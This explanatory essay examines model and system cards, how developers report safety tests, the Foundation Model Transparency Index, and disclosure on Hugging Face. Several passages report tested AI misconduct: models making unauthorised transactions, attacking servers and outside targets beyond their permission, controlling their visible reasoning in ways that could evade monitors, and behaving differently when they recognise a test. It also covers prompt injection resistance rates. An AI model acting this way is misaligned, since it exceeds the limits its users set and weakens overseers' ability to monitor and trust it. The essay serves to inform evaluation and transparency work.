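OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adjusts HealthBench scores for length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet the criteria in a rubric even if patients would find it harder to use. It subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies. GPT-5.5, an older model, averaged 2,313 characters, and its score fell from 58.4 to 56.5. GPT-6 Astra averaged 1,760 characters, and its score rose from 56.9 to 58.3, so it ranks below GPT-5.5 before the adjustment and above it afterwards. OpenAI publishes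 both scores and has a good reason for adjusting, but the ranking of the two models now depends on how large a length penalty is chosen.

Tests of refusals still use part of the confusion matrix. Testers sort requests into harmful and harmless ones, then count how often the system helps with the harmful ones and how often it refuses the harmless ones. These rates are like the false negative and false positive rates of a comment filter, but they don't measure the quality of the help. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both rates.

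### One model, many behaviours

A text generator's behaviour also depends on things outside the trained network. OpenAI tested its models in realistic email, browser and sales software where they could do things the user had not approved. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0 per cent. When the testers gave the model a written policy on when to stop and ask the user, the rate fell to 7.4 per cent. Most users never see such instructions, and a deployer can write different ones.

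Small changes to the task can also change how a system behaves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as submitting harmful code to someone else's software project, in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

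Documents a system reads can also redirect it. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping the system will follow them. On OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of such attacks. Gray Swan, an outside security company, used 1,810 attacks of its own and estimated an 8.5 per cent chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. Both figures are reasonable measures of the same weakness, but they would give readers very different impressions if reported alone.

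Adding filters to a model can create a second product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

A test result applies to a particular combination of model, instructions, settings and safeguards, and one document can report results for several combinations. For example, OpenAI ran its tests for users under 18 with their protections switched on, but it left out its production safeguards when testing jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training to refuse.

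### What survives of the nine sections

Most of Mitchell and colleagues' nine headings still make sense for a text generator, though some need different contents.

| Section of the 2018 card | How well it suits a text generator |
|---|---|
| Model details | Well, if the version also covers instructions, filters and settings |
| Intended use | Well for exclusions, poorly for permitted uses, which are almost unlimited |
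| Factors | Well, but wording, language and settings now matter alongside groups of people |
| Metrics | Poorly for open-ended tasks, where rubrics and grading models replace error rates |
| Evaluation data | Well for public tests, less well for tests built from private conversations |
| Training data | Well, since the questions are the same for any model |
| Quantitative analyses | Only for a stated set of prompts and settings |
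| Ethical considerations | Well, and this part has grown the most |
| Caveats and recommendations | Well, and readers need them more |

The intended-use section of a model card has perhaps lost the most practical value. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) recommends the model for software engineering, agent tasks and "complex knowledge workflows". That description is so broad that a court or regulator would struggle to identify any office work it excludes.

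### From model card to system card

The early cards for text generators were stricter about use. OpenAI's card for GPT-2, released in 2019, followed the model card format and named AI researchers and practitioners as the main intended users. OpenAI did not support uses that required the text to be true, because such models do not distinguish fact from fiction. It also advised against putting the model into systems that interact with people unless the deployer first studied the relevant biases. An airline's customer-service chatbot would have been out of scope. OpenAI reported no significant difference between the two largest versions in tests for gender, racial and religious bias, but this comparison did not show how biased either version was.

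OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and its model card named developers using the paid API as the intended direct users. The card described the model's limits mostly in words: it worked best in English, behaved unpredictably on unfamiliar requests and reproduced stereotypes from its training text. OpenAI was selling access to a model whose uses other companies would choose, so a list of intended uses could no longer cover them.

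Meta introduced its "system cards" in 2022 to explain to the public how Instagram orders the posts in a user's feed. Several models together determine that order, so a card for any one of them would not have explained it.

In March 2023 OpenAI published a system card of about 60 pages for GPT-4. More than 50 outside experts had tried to elicit harmful behaviour from the model, on subjects ranging from invented facts to weapons and cybersecurity. The Alignment Research Center had tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found them ineffective at it. OpenAI compared an early version with the one it launched to show what safety training had changed. It presented biases mostly through examples. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size and the details of its training data, citing competition and safety. Ethical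 considerations, which were one of nine sections in the 2018 model card, took up most of the GPT-4 document, and there was less detail about the model itself.

The names "model card" and "system card" no longer separate the two kinds of document. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has "System Card" on its title page and "this model card" in its introduction. It deals mainly with malicious use, loss of control and dangerous capabilities. Google keeps the name "model card" for short documents and publishes its detailed safety tests separately. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers safeguards, weapons-related and cybersecurity risks, and external testing.

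### What current cards contain

The cards that OpenAI and Google published in September 2026 differ enormously in how much they measure.

| | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | Safe handling of hard requests, resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection, health advice, factual errors, unauthorised actions, deception, and how easily monitors detect misbehaviour | General ability, and the change since the previous model on five automated tests of safety, tone and refusals |
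| Described only in words | Training data, the method of alignment training, safeguards on use inside the company | Intended uses, known limitations, attempts by specialist staff to provoke failures, dangerous capabilities |
| Absent | Names or sizes of datasets in the section on training data; ordinary error rates for the tests that use deliberately hard prompts | Absolute safety rates, numbers of test prompts, safety results for separate languages or groups of people |

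Google's safety results are hard to use because it reports only changes. Gemini 3.8 Flash did 5.4 percentage points worse than Gemini 3.7 Flash on safety across several languages. Violations could have risen from 1 per cent to 6.4 per cent, more than a sixfold increase, or from 40 per cent to 45.4 per cent, which would make the new model slightly worse than one that was already bad. The card doesn't show which, and the whole rise could come from one language. Google calls the regression slight and says its staff checked the losses and found that they were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious.

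The card also refers readers ten times to the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, including for training data, safety policies and acceptable uses. The entry on acceptable uses names the older model by mistake. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* then refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for acceptable uses. Google's index, *Model cards*, dates the three cards between 21 July and 2 September 2026, so it is understandable that nobody rewrote everything each time. But someone who wants to know what Google permits has to consult several documents. OpenAI did the same on a smaller scale in *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which introduced GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and described the company's safety approach as largely the same as in two earlier cards.

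Anthropic's cards are the longest. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the 122-page card for Claude 4 devoted about 10 pages to general safety tests, 36 to severe risks and 29 to alignment (whether the model pursues the aims its developer intended). Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, and its tests range from virology knowledge to running a vending business.

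### Dangerous capabilities and subgroup results

The newer tests have one clear advantage over the 2018 format, which lacked thresholds. Companies now publish thresholds and connect them to safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own risk framework, which means that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI says it responded by encrypting the model's files and more strictly isolating and monitoring its work, among other measures. A forum can ask whether OpenAI put those measures in place.

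The tests also reveal problems that would not appear in a table of error rates by group. Monitors often look for misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before replying. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while obeying arbitrary rules about that reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For passages of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent. A model that can control its visible reasoning this well could be harder to monitor, as OpenAI says near the start of the card.

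Developers report results for different groups of people less consistently, though some still do. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, reviewed recent technical reports and found that their coverage of bias varied. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 mentions BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a text doesn't give enough information to answer a question. The developers of Mixtral, a French model, used BBQ and one other test. The report on DeepSeek 3, a Chinese model, contains little or no explicit discussion of bias.

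Even a full set of BBQ results would not replace disaggregated evaluation, because BBQ measures only a tendency to stereotype in a particular kind of question. A founder who suspects that a language system marks down graduates of ordinary universities, as Facchini's models did, needs a test of that system on that task, and neither a BBQ score nor a cybersecurity threshold helps much. The shift seems to have improved public knowledge of rare, severe harms more than individual users' knowledge of everyday unfairness.

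### No failures in a thousand tests

Many of the most reassuring entries in current cards are zeros. Suppose that testers run 1,000 independent conversations and observe no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)^1000. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5 per cent, so

(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.003, or 3 in 1,000.

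If a system completes a large number *n* of tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 tests, the bound is about 3 in 1,000. If the public then holds 10 million similar conversations with the system, that rate would produce about 30,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot rule out 30,000.

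| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in 10 million similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 1,500 |
| 54,218 | 0.0055% | about 550 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The middle rows correspond to real results in OpenAI's Astra card. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found no falsified data labels in 20,000 runs of a research task whose prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra, and its monitor raised no flags at the highest severity level. The monitor raised 34 flags at the next level down, which includes actions such as deleting stored data without asking. That rate is only 0.063 per cent, but it would mean about 6,300 flags in 10 million similar tasks.

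The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If 1,000 tests consist of five rewordings of each of 200 requests, and all five rewordings of a request always pass or fail together, the testers have only 200 independent tests. The upper bound then rises to 1.5 per cent, or 150,000 failures in 10 million conversations.

It also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is usually the weaker assumption. Tests can make a model look worse or better than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI built many of its tests from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, where failures should be rarer. But a model may also behave better when it recognises a test. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6 per cent of Apollo's samples. Given this awareness and the short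 time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

Astra's hacking tests show how poorly a clean result on one test can predict a model's behaviour in another. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, OpenAI built a test in which a model works on a very hard hacking problem next to a vulnerable server that it has no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that server in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra did so in none. Yet in the UK institute's exercises, Astra went beyond its assigned target in 12 per cent of the runs whose instructions did not mention the internet. The institute cautions that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, so it might act differently against real targets. Six days after publishing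 the card, OpenAI expanded its warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

### Fairness Cards

Vladimirova and colleagues argue that measuring unfairness in generated content has a similar problem. Two audits of the same model can reach opposite conclusions because the auditors chose different prompts, and existing documents seldom describe those choices well enough for readers to notice the difference. They propose a Fairness Card, a supplement to be published with a model, a system or a research claim about improved fairness.

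Its eight required entries cover:

- the version of the model and how the deployed system differs from it
- intended and excluded uses
- the harms under test and whose view defines them
- the groups of people, including combinations of groups
- the test procedure
- the measures and pass marks
- any corrections made and their side effects
- monitoring and updates after release.

The entry on test procedure is the most distinctive. Auditors would disclose their prompt families (different ways of eliciting similar content), how they reworded each prompt, and how many replies they collected. They would report the sampling settings, which control how random each word choice is, and the random seeds, which let others repeat the same random choices. They would also state whether they counted refusals as results. Many audits discard refusals as missing data, which hides any tendency to refuse some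 groups more often than others.

To demonstrate the problem, Vladimirova and colleagues audited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and filled in a model card for it. They asked for text about Christian men, Christian women, Muslim men and Muslim women in four occupations. Combining these with five wordings, two sampling settings, five seeds and four prompt families produced 3,200 replies, which they scored with keyword lists. They applied a simple rule that flags the model if stereotype keywords appear in more than 5 per cent of replies about any group.

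| Prompt family | Highest rate for any group | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a job applicant | 6.5% | Flagged |
| Continue a story | 23% | Flagged |
| Write notes on a workplace incident | 13% | Flagged |
| Write a personnel memo | 4% | Not flagged |

An auditor who used only memos would have cleared the model, while one who used only stories would have flagged it for every group. With the same prompts but different random seeds, the highest rate ranged from 9.4 to 12.5 per cent. The model refused at most once in 800 replies for any group, so the audit provides little evidence about unequal refusals.

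The result for stories is convincing, but the difference between memos and job applicants could easily be due to chance. Each rate is based on 200 replies, so 4 per cent is eight replies and 6.5 per cent is thirteen. The changing verdict also concerns how often stereotyped words appear overall, not whether the model treats one group worse than another. When Vladimirova and colleagues combined all four prompt families, the groups looked almost the same, with a largest gap of six percentage points on any measure.

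The Fairness Card proposal addresses the objection that a standard card would encourage companies to tick boxes and cite the result as proof of fairness. It responds that the card standardises what auditors disclose and leaves them free to disagree about what is fair. It also acknowledges that a company could still choose flattering prompts, and that disclosure cannot make an audit repeatable if the company keeps changing its system without notice. A shared set of prompt families for common tasks would deal with the problem of flattering prompts better than disclosure alone. Without one, readers of two Fairness Cards could see why the results differ but could not tell which model was fairer.

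### Long cards and their readers

Adding such detail would lengthen documents that many people already find too long. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) collects 22 model and system cards containing about 476,000 words. The system cards average about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours' reading. Even a blogger who regularly analyses these documents admits to skipping parts of Anthropic's 319 pages in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong.

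The argument for long model cards is that test conditions change what a result means. A one-page card for Astra might report that the model never attacked the forbidden server and leave out the UK institute's 60 runs. Detail also gives outsiders and the company something specific to correct. The change log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records two corrections made two days after the company released its June card. One fixed figures labeled with the wrong configuration, and the other fixed the effort setting at which Fable 5 had performed best on one test. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores nineteen days after publication because it had set up the original test wrongly.

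Short cards have drawn the opposite complaint, that they contain too little information. Google published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, found its information on safety tests "meager". The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents and their documentation, notes that Google gave no absolute numbers for the model's compliance with Google's usage policies. The 2026 card for Gemini 3.8 Flash also omits these numbers.

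Longer documents do not necessarily show readers the evidence behind a release decision. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of eight public documents from four companies, argues that the most decisive evidence can remain inside the organisation that produced it.

The length of a model card is fairly easy to deal with. OpenAI opens the Astra card with a seven-point summary, also available separately as its *Safety Overview*, which includes the bad news about monitoring. The lack of comparability is harder to fix, because summarizing the results of incompatible tests doesn't make them comparable. Campsie and colleagues found that companies often test different things, and that even when they report the same test, they may use different versions, tools or settings. Mitchell and colleagues hoped in 2018 that model cards would, among other benefits, allow comparison between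 suppliers. But OpenAI mostly compares Astra with its own earlier models, and Google compares Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 3.7 Flash, so a hospital choosing between the two companies would have to run its own tests.

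## How much do developers disclose?

The long system cards come from a few companies that sell access to leading models. Most downloadable models come from other developers, who post them on the sharing site Hugging Face and decide for themselves how much to write about them. Researchers have measured disclosure in both groups by counting cards, searching them for keywords and scoring companies against a checklist. The results depend heavily on what each method counts as disclosure.

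### Cards on Hugging Face

Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, examined all 55,280 models on Hugging Face on 4 July 2022 and found that 60.38 per cent had no card. They then compared a random sample of 378 cards with the 2018 format. Of these, 93.7 per cent had a section on model details, 57.7 per cent on training data and 52.4 per cent on intended use. Only one card (0.3 per cent) had a section on ethical considerations, and only one had a section on caveats and recommendations. One model with no ethical section generated tweets in the style of Mike Pence, the former US vice president. The intended-use section had a heading but no content in 31 per cent of cases.

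The site then grew much faster than its documentation improved. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) examined 456,545 models that were ready to use in June 2024. About 15.9 per cent had some documentation of how the developer had evaluated them, and 2.2 per cent had any documentation of risks. In a set of 7,902 open-source models, developers who reported evaluations were also more likely to describe risks. But among 789 models on Hugging Face's main public leaderboard, those with higher scores were less likely to have a description of risks and limitations. The leaderboard ranked models only on accuracy, so it did not reward developers for looking for faults.

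The missing cards are less alarming because hardly anyone uses most of these models. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected records of 2.9 million models and found only 97,940, about one in thirty, with more than 100 downloads. They used software to convert the information on those models' pages into standard inventories that other programs can read. The inventories always contained the basic required fields, but the fields for limitations and responsible use were often empty. Some of these gaps may come from the conversion, because the software can fail to put a limitation described in ordinary prose in the right field.

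### What a safety keyword shows

Almost all of the most popular models now have cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6 per cent had a card and 75.2 per cent had safety-specific fields. These figures don't show that documentation has improved since 2022, because the earlier survey covered every model on the site.

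Chae and colleagues measured safety content by searching each card for keywords from the risk categories of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Cards for 288 models contained a keyword about information security, cards for 256 contained one about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, and cards for 183 contained one about harmful bias. A model's number of downloads accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in how many keywords its card contained. The developer's identity mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to contain few.

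A keyword search takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but it detects whether a document mentions a topic, not whether it reports a finding. Two invented sentences about the comment filter described earlier show the difference. "This model may produce biased or harmful results" would match several likely keywords but give a deployer almost no information. "The filter flagged 30 per cent of harmless comments that mentioned an identity group and 4 per cent of the others" might match none, although a deployer could act on it. A word such as "biological" could also come from a list of exam subjects on which the developer tested the model. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often consist of general disclaimers, with no account of how the developer tested the model or what went wrong. The 75.2 per cent is therefore probably closer to an upper limit on useful safety disclosure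 than to an estimate of it.

The result on popularity has the same weakness because it is based on how many safety words a card contains. It also covers only the top 500 models. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues compared the more-downloaded half of their sample with the less-downloaded half and found moderate differences in several sections, so popularity may matter across the whole site even if it doesn't among the top models.

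Model cards look less complete when graded for depth than when searched for words. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) graded 100 Hugging Face cards on whether each subject was absent, mentioned or described in detail. More than 90 per cent of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65 per cent covered safety evaluation and 60 per cent covered bias, but often superficially. Developers also used 97 different headings for information about how to use a model, so any automatic search is likely to miss some of it.

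### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

For large companies the best-known measurement is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton started in October 2023. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many purposes, and the category includes the models behind today's language systems. The team scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, divide them into three groups:

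- 34 on what goes into a model, such as the size of the training data and how the company pays the people who produce it
- 30 on the model and its release, such as whether the company publishes risk evaluations when it releases the model
- 36 on what happens afterwards, such as how the company enforces its acceptable use policy.

In 2025 the team asked 23 companies to report on all 100 indicators for their flagship model, and seven did. The team gathered public information on six more, including Anthropic and xAI, with help from an AI agent whose findings the researchers checked. Two team members then scored each company separately on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Every company received its draft scores and had a week to make an initial response. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures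 on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by about 10 points.

The Index therefore prompts disclosure as well as measuring it, but it also rewards companies that take part. Those that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that didn't, partly because they could publish facts outsiders wouldn't have found.

A company earns a point for disclosing something specific, even if the disclosure is wrong or unfavorable. For its Granite model, IBM reported seven scores between 0.81 and 0.87 on one test of harmful output, from which readers can learn little about when the model fails. A company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks certain information and naming the party that has it. IBM and Writer, a company that sells language systems to businesses, told the team that they know little about how their customers use their models, and both scored highly on usage data.

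| Edition | Companies scored | Who gathered the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | The companies for seven, the researchers for six | 41 | 95 |

IBM's 95 in 2025 is the highest score so far. The image company Midjourney and xAI shared the lowest score that year, 14.

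### Did companies disclose less in 2025?

The average fell by 17 points from 2024 to 2025, but the team had changed most of the test. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 adapted older ones and 9 were unchanged. Many of the adapted ones were stricter. Under the old rules, for example, a company could earn a point by saying its language model was capable of "text generation". It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

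The companies in the Index changed too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team's own summary, gives the four companies new to the Index an average score of 21.5, with 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. The nine companies scored in both years averaged about 49 in 2025, down only five or six points. Most of the 17-point drop therefore came from changes in which companies were included.

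Even the smaller drop has several possible causes. All nine companies had written their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. Mistral, which fell from 55 to 18, had also replaced its downloadable flagship model with a closed one. The other companies presumably lost some points to the stricter indicators, which makes the rises at IBM (from 64 to 95) and Writer (from 56 to 72) more impressive.

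The better evidence of a decline is Wan and colleagues' list of companies that stopped disclosing particular facts. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power. Meta described the behaviours it permitted and prohibited for Llama 2, but published no similar account for Llama 4. These examples show that some companies became more secretive about some things, but the averages can't show how much more secretive the industry became. For the same reasons, the rise from 37 in 2023 to 41 in 2025 is not evidence of slow improvement.

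The 2024 increase also needs careful interpretation. Companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each because the team had started asking them for reports. This helped readers, but it depended on companies' willingness to respond. Of the companies the team approached, 74 per cent submitted reports in 2024 and only 30 per cent did in 2025.

The team does not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December. The latest scores therefore describe models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which both companies have since replaced several times.

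### What companies hide most

Companies disclose least about their training data. On average, they met 15 per cent of the indicators on the data's basic properties, such as its size and the languages in it, and eight of the thirteen companies met none. They met 26 per cent of the indicators on computing power and 25 per cent of those on usage, but 69 per cent of those on acceptable use policies. Every company published its terms of use. Both kinds of document also protect the company if a customer sues.

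Usage figures matter for accountability. If a system gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 100,000, an outsider can't estimate how many people that affects without knowing how many conversations the system has. No company in the Index published detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model.

Companies published far more about their models' capabilities than about their risks. Twelve of the thirteen companies released capability results, which help to sell the product. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks beforehand and published the results at release. Few of the published tests are easy to check. Two companies released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests.

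No company adequately reported train-test overlap, which is the extent to which test questions also appear in the training data. A model trained on the test questions may have memorised the answers, so its score would exaggerate its ability on new questions. Outsiders can't easily measure the overlap, because they would need the training data.

### Late and missing cards

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro became the best-known case of a late model card. Google released the model in late March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the six-page card about three weeks later. Until then, the public could use the model without being able to read its safety results. The experimental label may be a fair warning about quality, but it makes little difference to someone who acts on a wrong answer. If documentation is due only once a company drops that label, the company can decide how long the public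 goes without a card.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, or one at the leading edge of capability. That is a sensible way to decide which models to test for weapons-related dangers, since a model weaker than its predecessors is unlikely to add to them. The reasoning is less convincing for everyday errors, because a cheaper and less capable model may answer more customers and make more mistakes.

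The gap is wider for products built from these models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 agents, systems that can take actions such as browsing or writing code. Only four had system cards of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 agents, the developer disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about third-party testing. Companies that sell agents to businesses mostly described safety in terms of data security and compliance. A card for the underlying model, where one exists, doesn't fill this gap, because few developers had tested the agent as a whole.

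### Length and information

Cards for the leading models of 2026 are easy to find and often very long, though Google's card for Gemini 3.8 Flash is short. Free Systems' index of model cards lists 28 models from nine companies and puts OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra at about 28,000 words.

The Astra card is longer than Google's, but it is more informative mainly because it gives actual failure rates, while Google's gives only changes since the previous model. Google could fix this by adding the absolute rate for each of its five automated tests, which would also let readers work out the previous model's rates. The Astra card's extra length doesn't help on training data, which OpenAI describes only in general terms.

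Extra words can also make secrecy look like disclosure. In the 2025 Index, the entries for Anthropic on 27 of the 100 indicators repeat the same statement that the information is proprietary and that the company withholds it to protect its competitive position. Companies previously left some indicators blank. The new practice is slightly better because readers learn that the company is withholding the information on purpose, but they learn nothing else.

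A high checklist score is no more reliable than length as a sign of openness. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 models by majority vote. xAI scored about 80 per cent, among the best of all developers, in the same month that the Transparency Index gave it 14 out of 100. The scores probably differ mainly because the checklists cover different things. Mamirov and colleagues give 45 per cent of the marks for safety evaluation and severe risks, which are the focus of xAI's recent documents. The Index gives a third of its points for data, computing power and other inputs, and more for usage and enforcement, and xAI disclosed very little about any of these. The Index also scored an older model, Grok 3. xAI's documents might be quite useful to a deployer worried about jailbreaks, but they would not help an author who wants to know whether xAI trained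 on her books.

### Reasons for withholding information

Companies most often cite trade secrets as their reason for withholding information. Google told the Index team that competitors could work out its approach from figures for computing power combined with details of a model's design and data. Wan and colleagues reply that disclosure varies too much between companies for competition to explain it. IBM met every indicator on inputs and reported that one Granite model cost about $10 million, of which $4 million went on processing data. IBM's example shows that a company can publish such information and stay in business, but Google might lose more by doing so, because IBM's small models are not what rivals are trying to copy. Trade secrecy is a fairly strong reason to withhold the design of a leading model, but a much weaker reason to withhold how often that model gives unsafe answers, because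 a competitor could not use that figure to build anything.

Security is the second common reason. Google argues that details of training data could help people poison it by planting material that corrupts the model, and that technical figures could help attackers reverse-engineer a model. Some details clearly should stay private. But Google and Anthropic, which both cite security when they decline to answer other questions, disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the Index's point for that topic. A company can describe the kind of protection it uses without revealing how to get past it, and Wan and colleagues think that disclosure at this level weakens security little or not at all.

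Legal exposure probably explains much of the secrecy that companies attribute to other causes. Copyright holders have sued several developers over training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A published list of sources would help the next claimant, and published results on risks could help a customer prove that the company knew about a danger. This gives companies a rational reason for silence, but it is a poor justification to the public, because the evidence a claimant would want is often what a court needs to judge the company's conduct. Whichever company discloses first is at a disadvantage, as OpenAI's child-safety classifier showed, and a legal duty on all companies to disclose would remove much of that disadvantage.

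The last reason is that good documentation takes time and money. Mamirov and colleagues point out that it requires staff time and cooperation between engineers, safety researchers and communications teams, and that companies rushing to release a product treat it as secondary. One company told the Index team that it was too busy to write a report. Lack of time is a fair excuse for volunteers on Hugging Face. Chakraborti and colleagues cite an internal survey by the site in which people found the section on risks the longest and hardest part of a card to complete. Testing for risks takes far more work than describing them. Large developers have less of an excuse, at least for facts they already have, such as the size of a dataset or the name of a computing supplier.

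Whether customers ask for the information seems to matter as much as any of these reasons. The four companies in the Index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, while the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged about 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on someone else's model takes on some of its risks, and so wants to know about the model's data and failures before buying. The pattern is tentative, because the first group has only four companies and one of them, Amazon, scored just 39. But it fits the incentives, since a person using a free chatbot has no contract to negotiate and usually doesn't know what to ask for.

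## Does documentation change what developers and users do?

A customer who asks for a model card gains little unless somebody acts on what it contains. Supporters of cards claim that writing one makes developers examine their own model, because they have to write something under headings such as "Ethical considerations". They also claim that reading a card helps people choose a suitable model and use it within its limits. Researchers have tested these claims in only a few experiments, most of them small. The best known took place in 2022.

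### Prompting developers while they work

Simply asking developers to write cards seems to have little effect. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, checked 132 documents against 22 yes-or-no questions based on the 2018 format. Hugging Face labels every model's description file "Model card" and offers training in writing one. Yet the 50 Hugging Face cards in the sample contained about as much information as 30 documents from the code-sharing site GitHub that did not mention model cards. Only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias. Companies and GitHub developers who had chosen the format themselves covered more of it, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

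Bhat and colleagues suspected that developers treated the model card as an afterthought, so they built DocML, a tool that puts the card in the program where data scientists write and run code. It displays the card's sections beside the code, explains each section when the cursor passes over its title, links to good examples, and warns about empty sections before the user exports the card. They call these prompts "nudging". For "traceability", users can link a section of the card to the code it describes, which makes it easier to check one against the other.

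The researchers recruited 16 people who had shared a model before, and randomly gave DocML to eight of them. In sessions of about an hour, each person chose between two models and completed a poor card, then built a new model from the same data and updated the card. Three of the eight DocML users wrote about ethics. They noted, for example, that the model used race and ethnicity, and one described the model's possible impact on two groups. None of the other eight mentioned ethics, and most of what they added concerned the model's performance. DocML users also wrote more about the context in which the model was developed, and kept the card more consistent with their working notes.

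The DocML users were no better than the others at correcting mistakes. The researchers had left three errors in the card without telling anyone, so each group had 24 chances to fix one. The DocML users fixed nine and the others fixed ten.

The result on ethics is encouraging but weak. If three of the 16 people would have written about ethics with or without the tool, the chance of all three being in the DocML group is one in ten. One of the three also got access to the tool only at the end of the second task, because of a technical fault. Everyone had just been told about model cards, so the experiment could not properly test the value of a reminder, as Bhat and colleagues acknowledge. They also compared the documents and how people wrote them, not the models. Noting that a model uses race is a step towards reconsidering its use, but the study can't show whether anyone would have removed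 that information, run another test or delayed a release.

More recent evidence on developers is indirect. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) examined 26 ethics guidelines, several earlier studies and ten actual cards, and found that developers mostly emphasise capabilities and reliability while overlooking fairness, explainability and users' autonomy. This doesn't refute the claim that writing a card prompts reflection, because a developer may think hard about fairness and write nothing down. But if writing a card reliably had that effect, more of the reflection should be visible in the cards. The Transparency Index has led companies to disclose more, but its scores don't show whether disclosure led any company to change a model.

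### What readers understand

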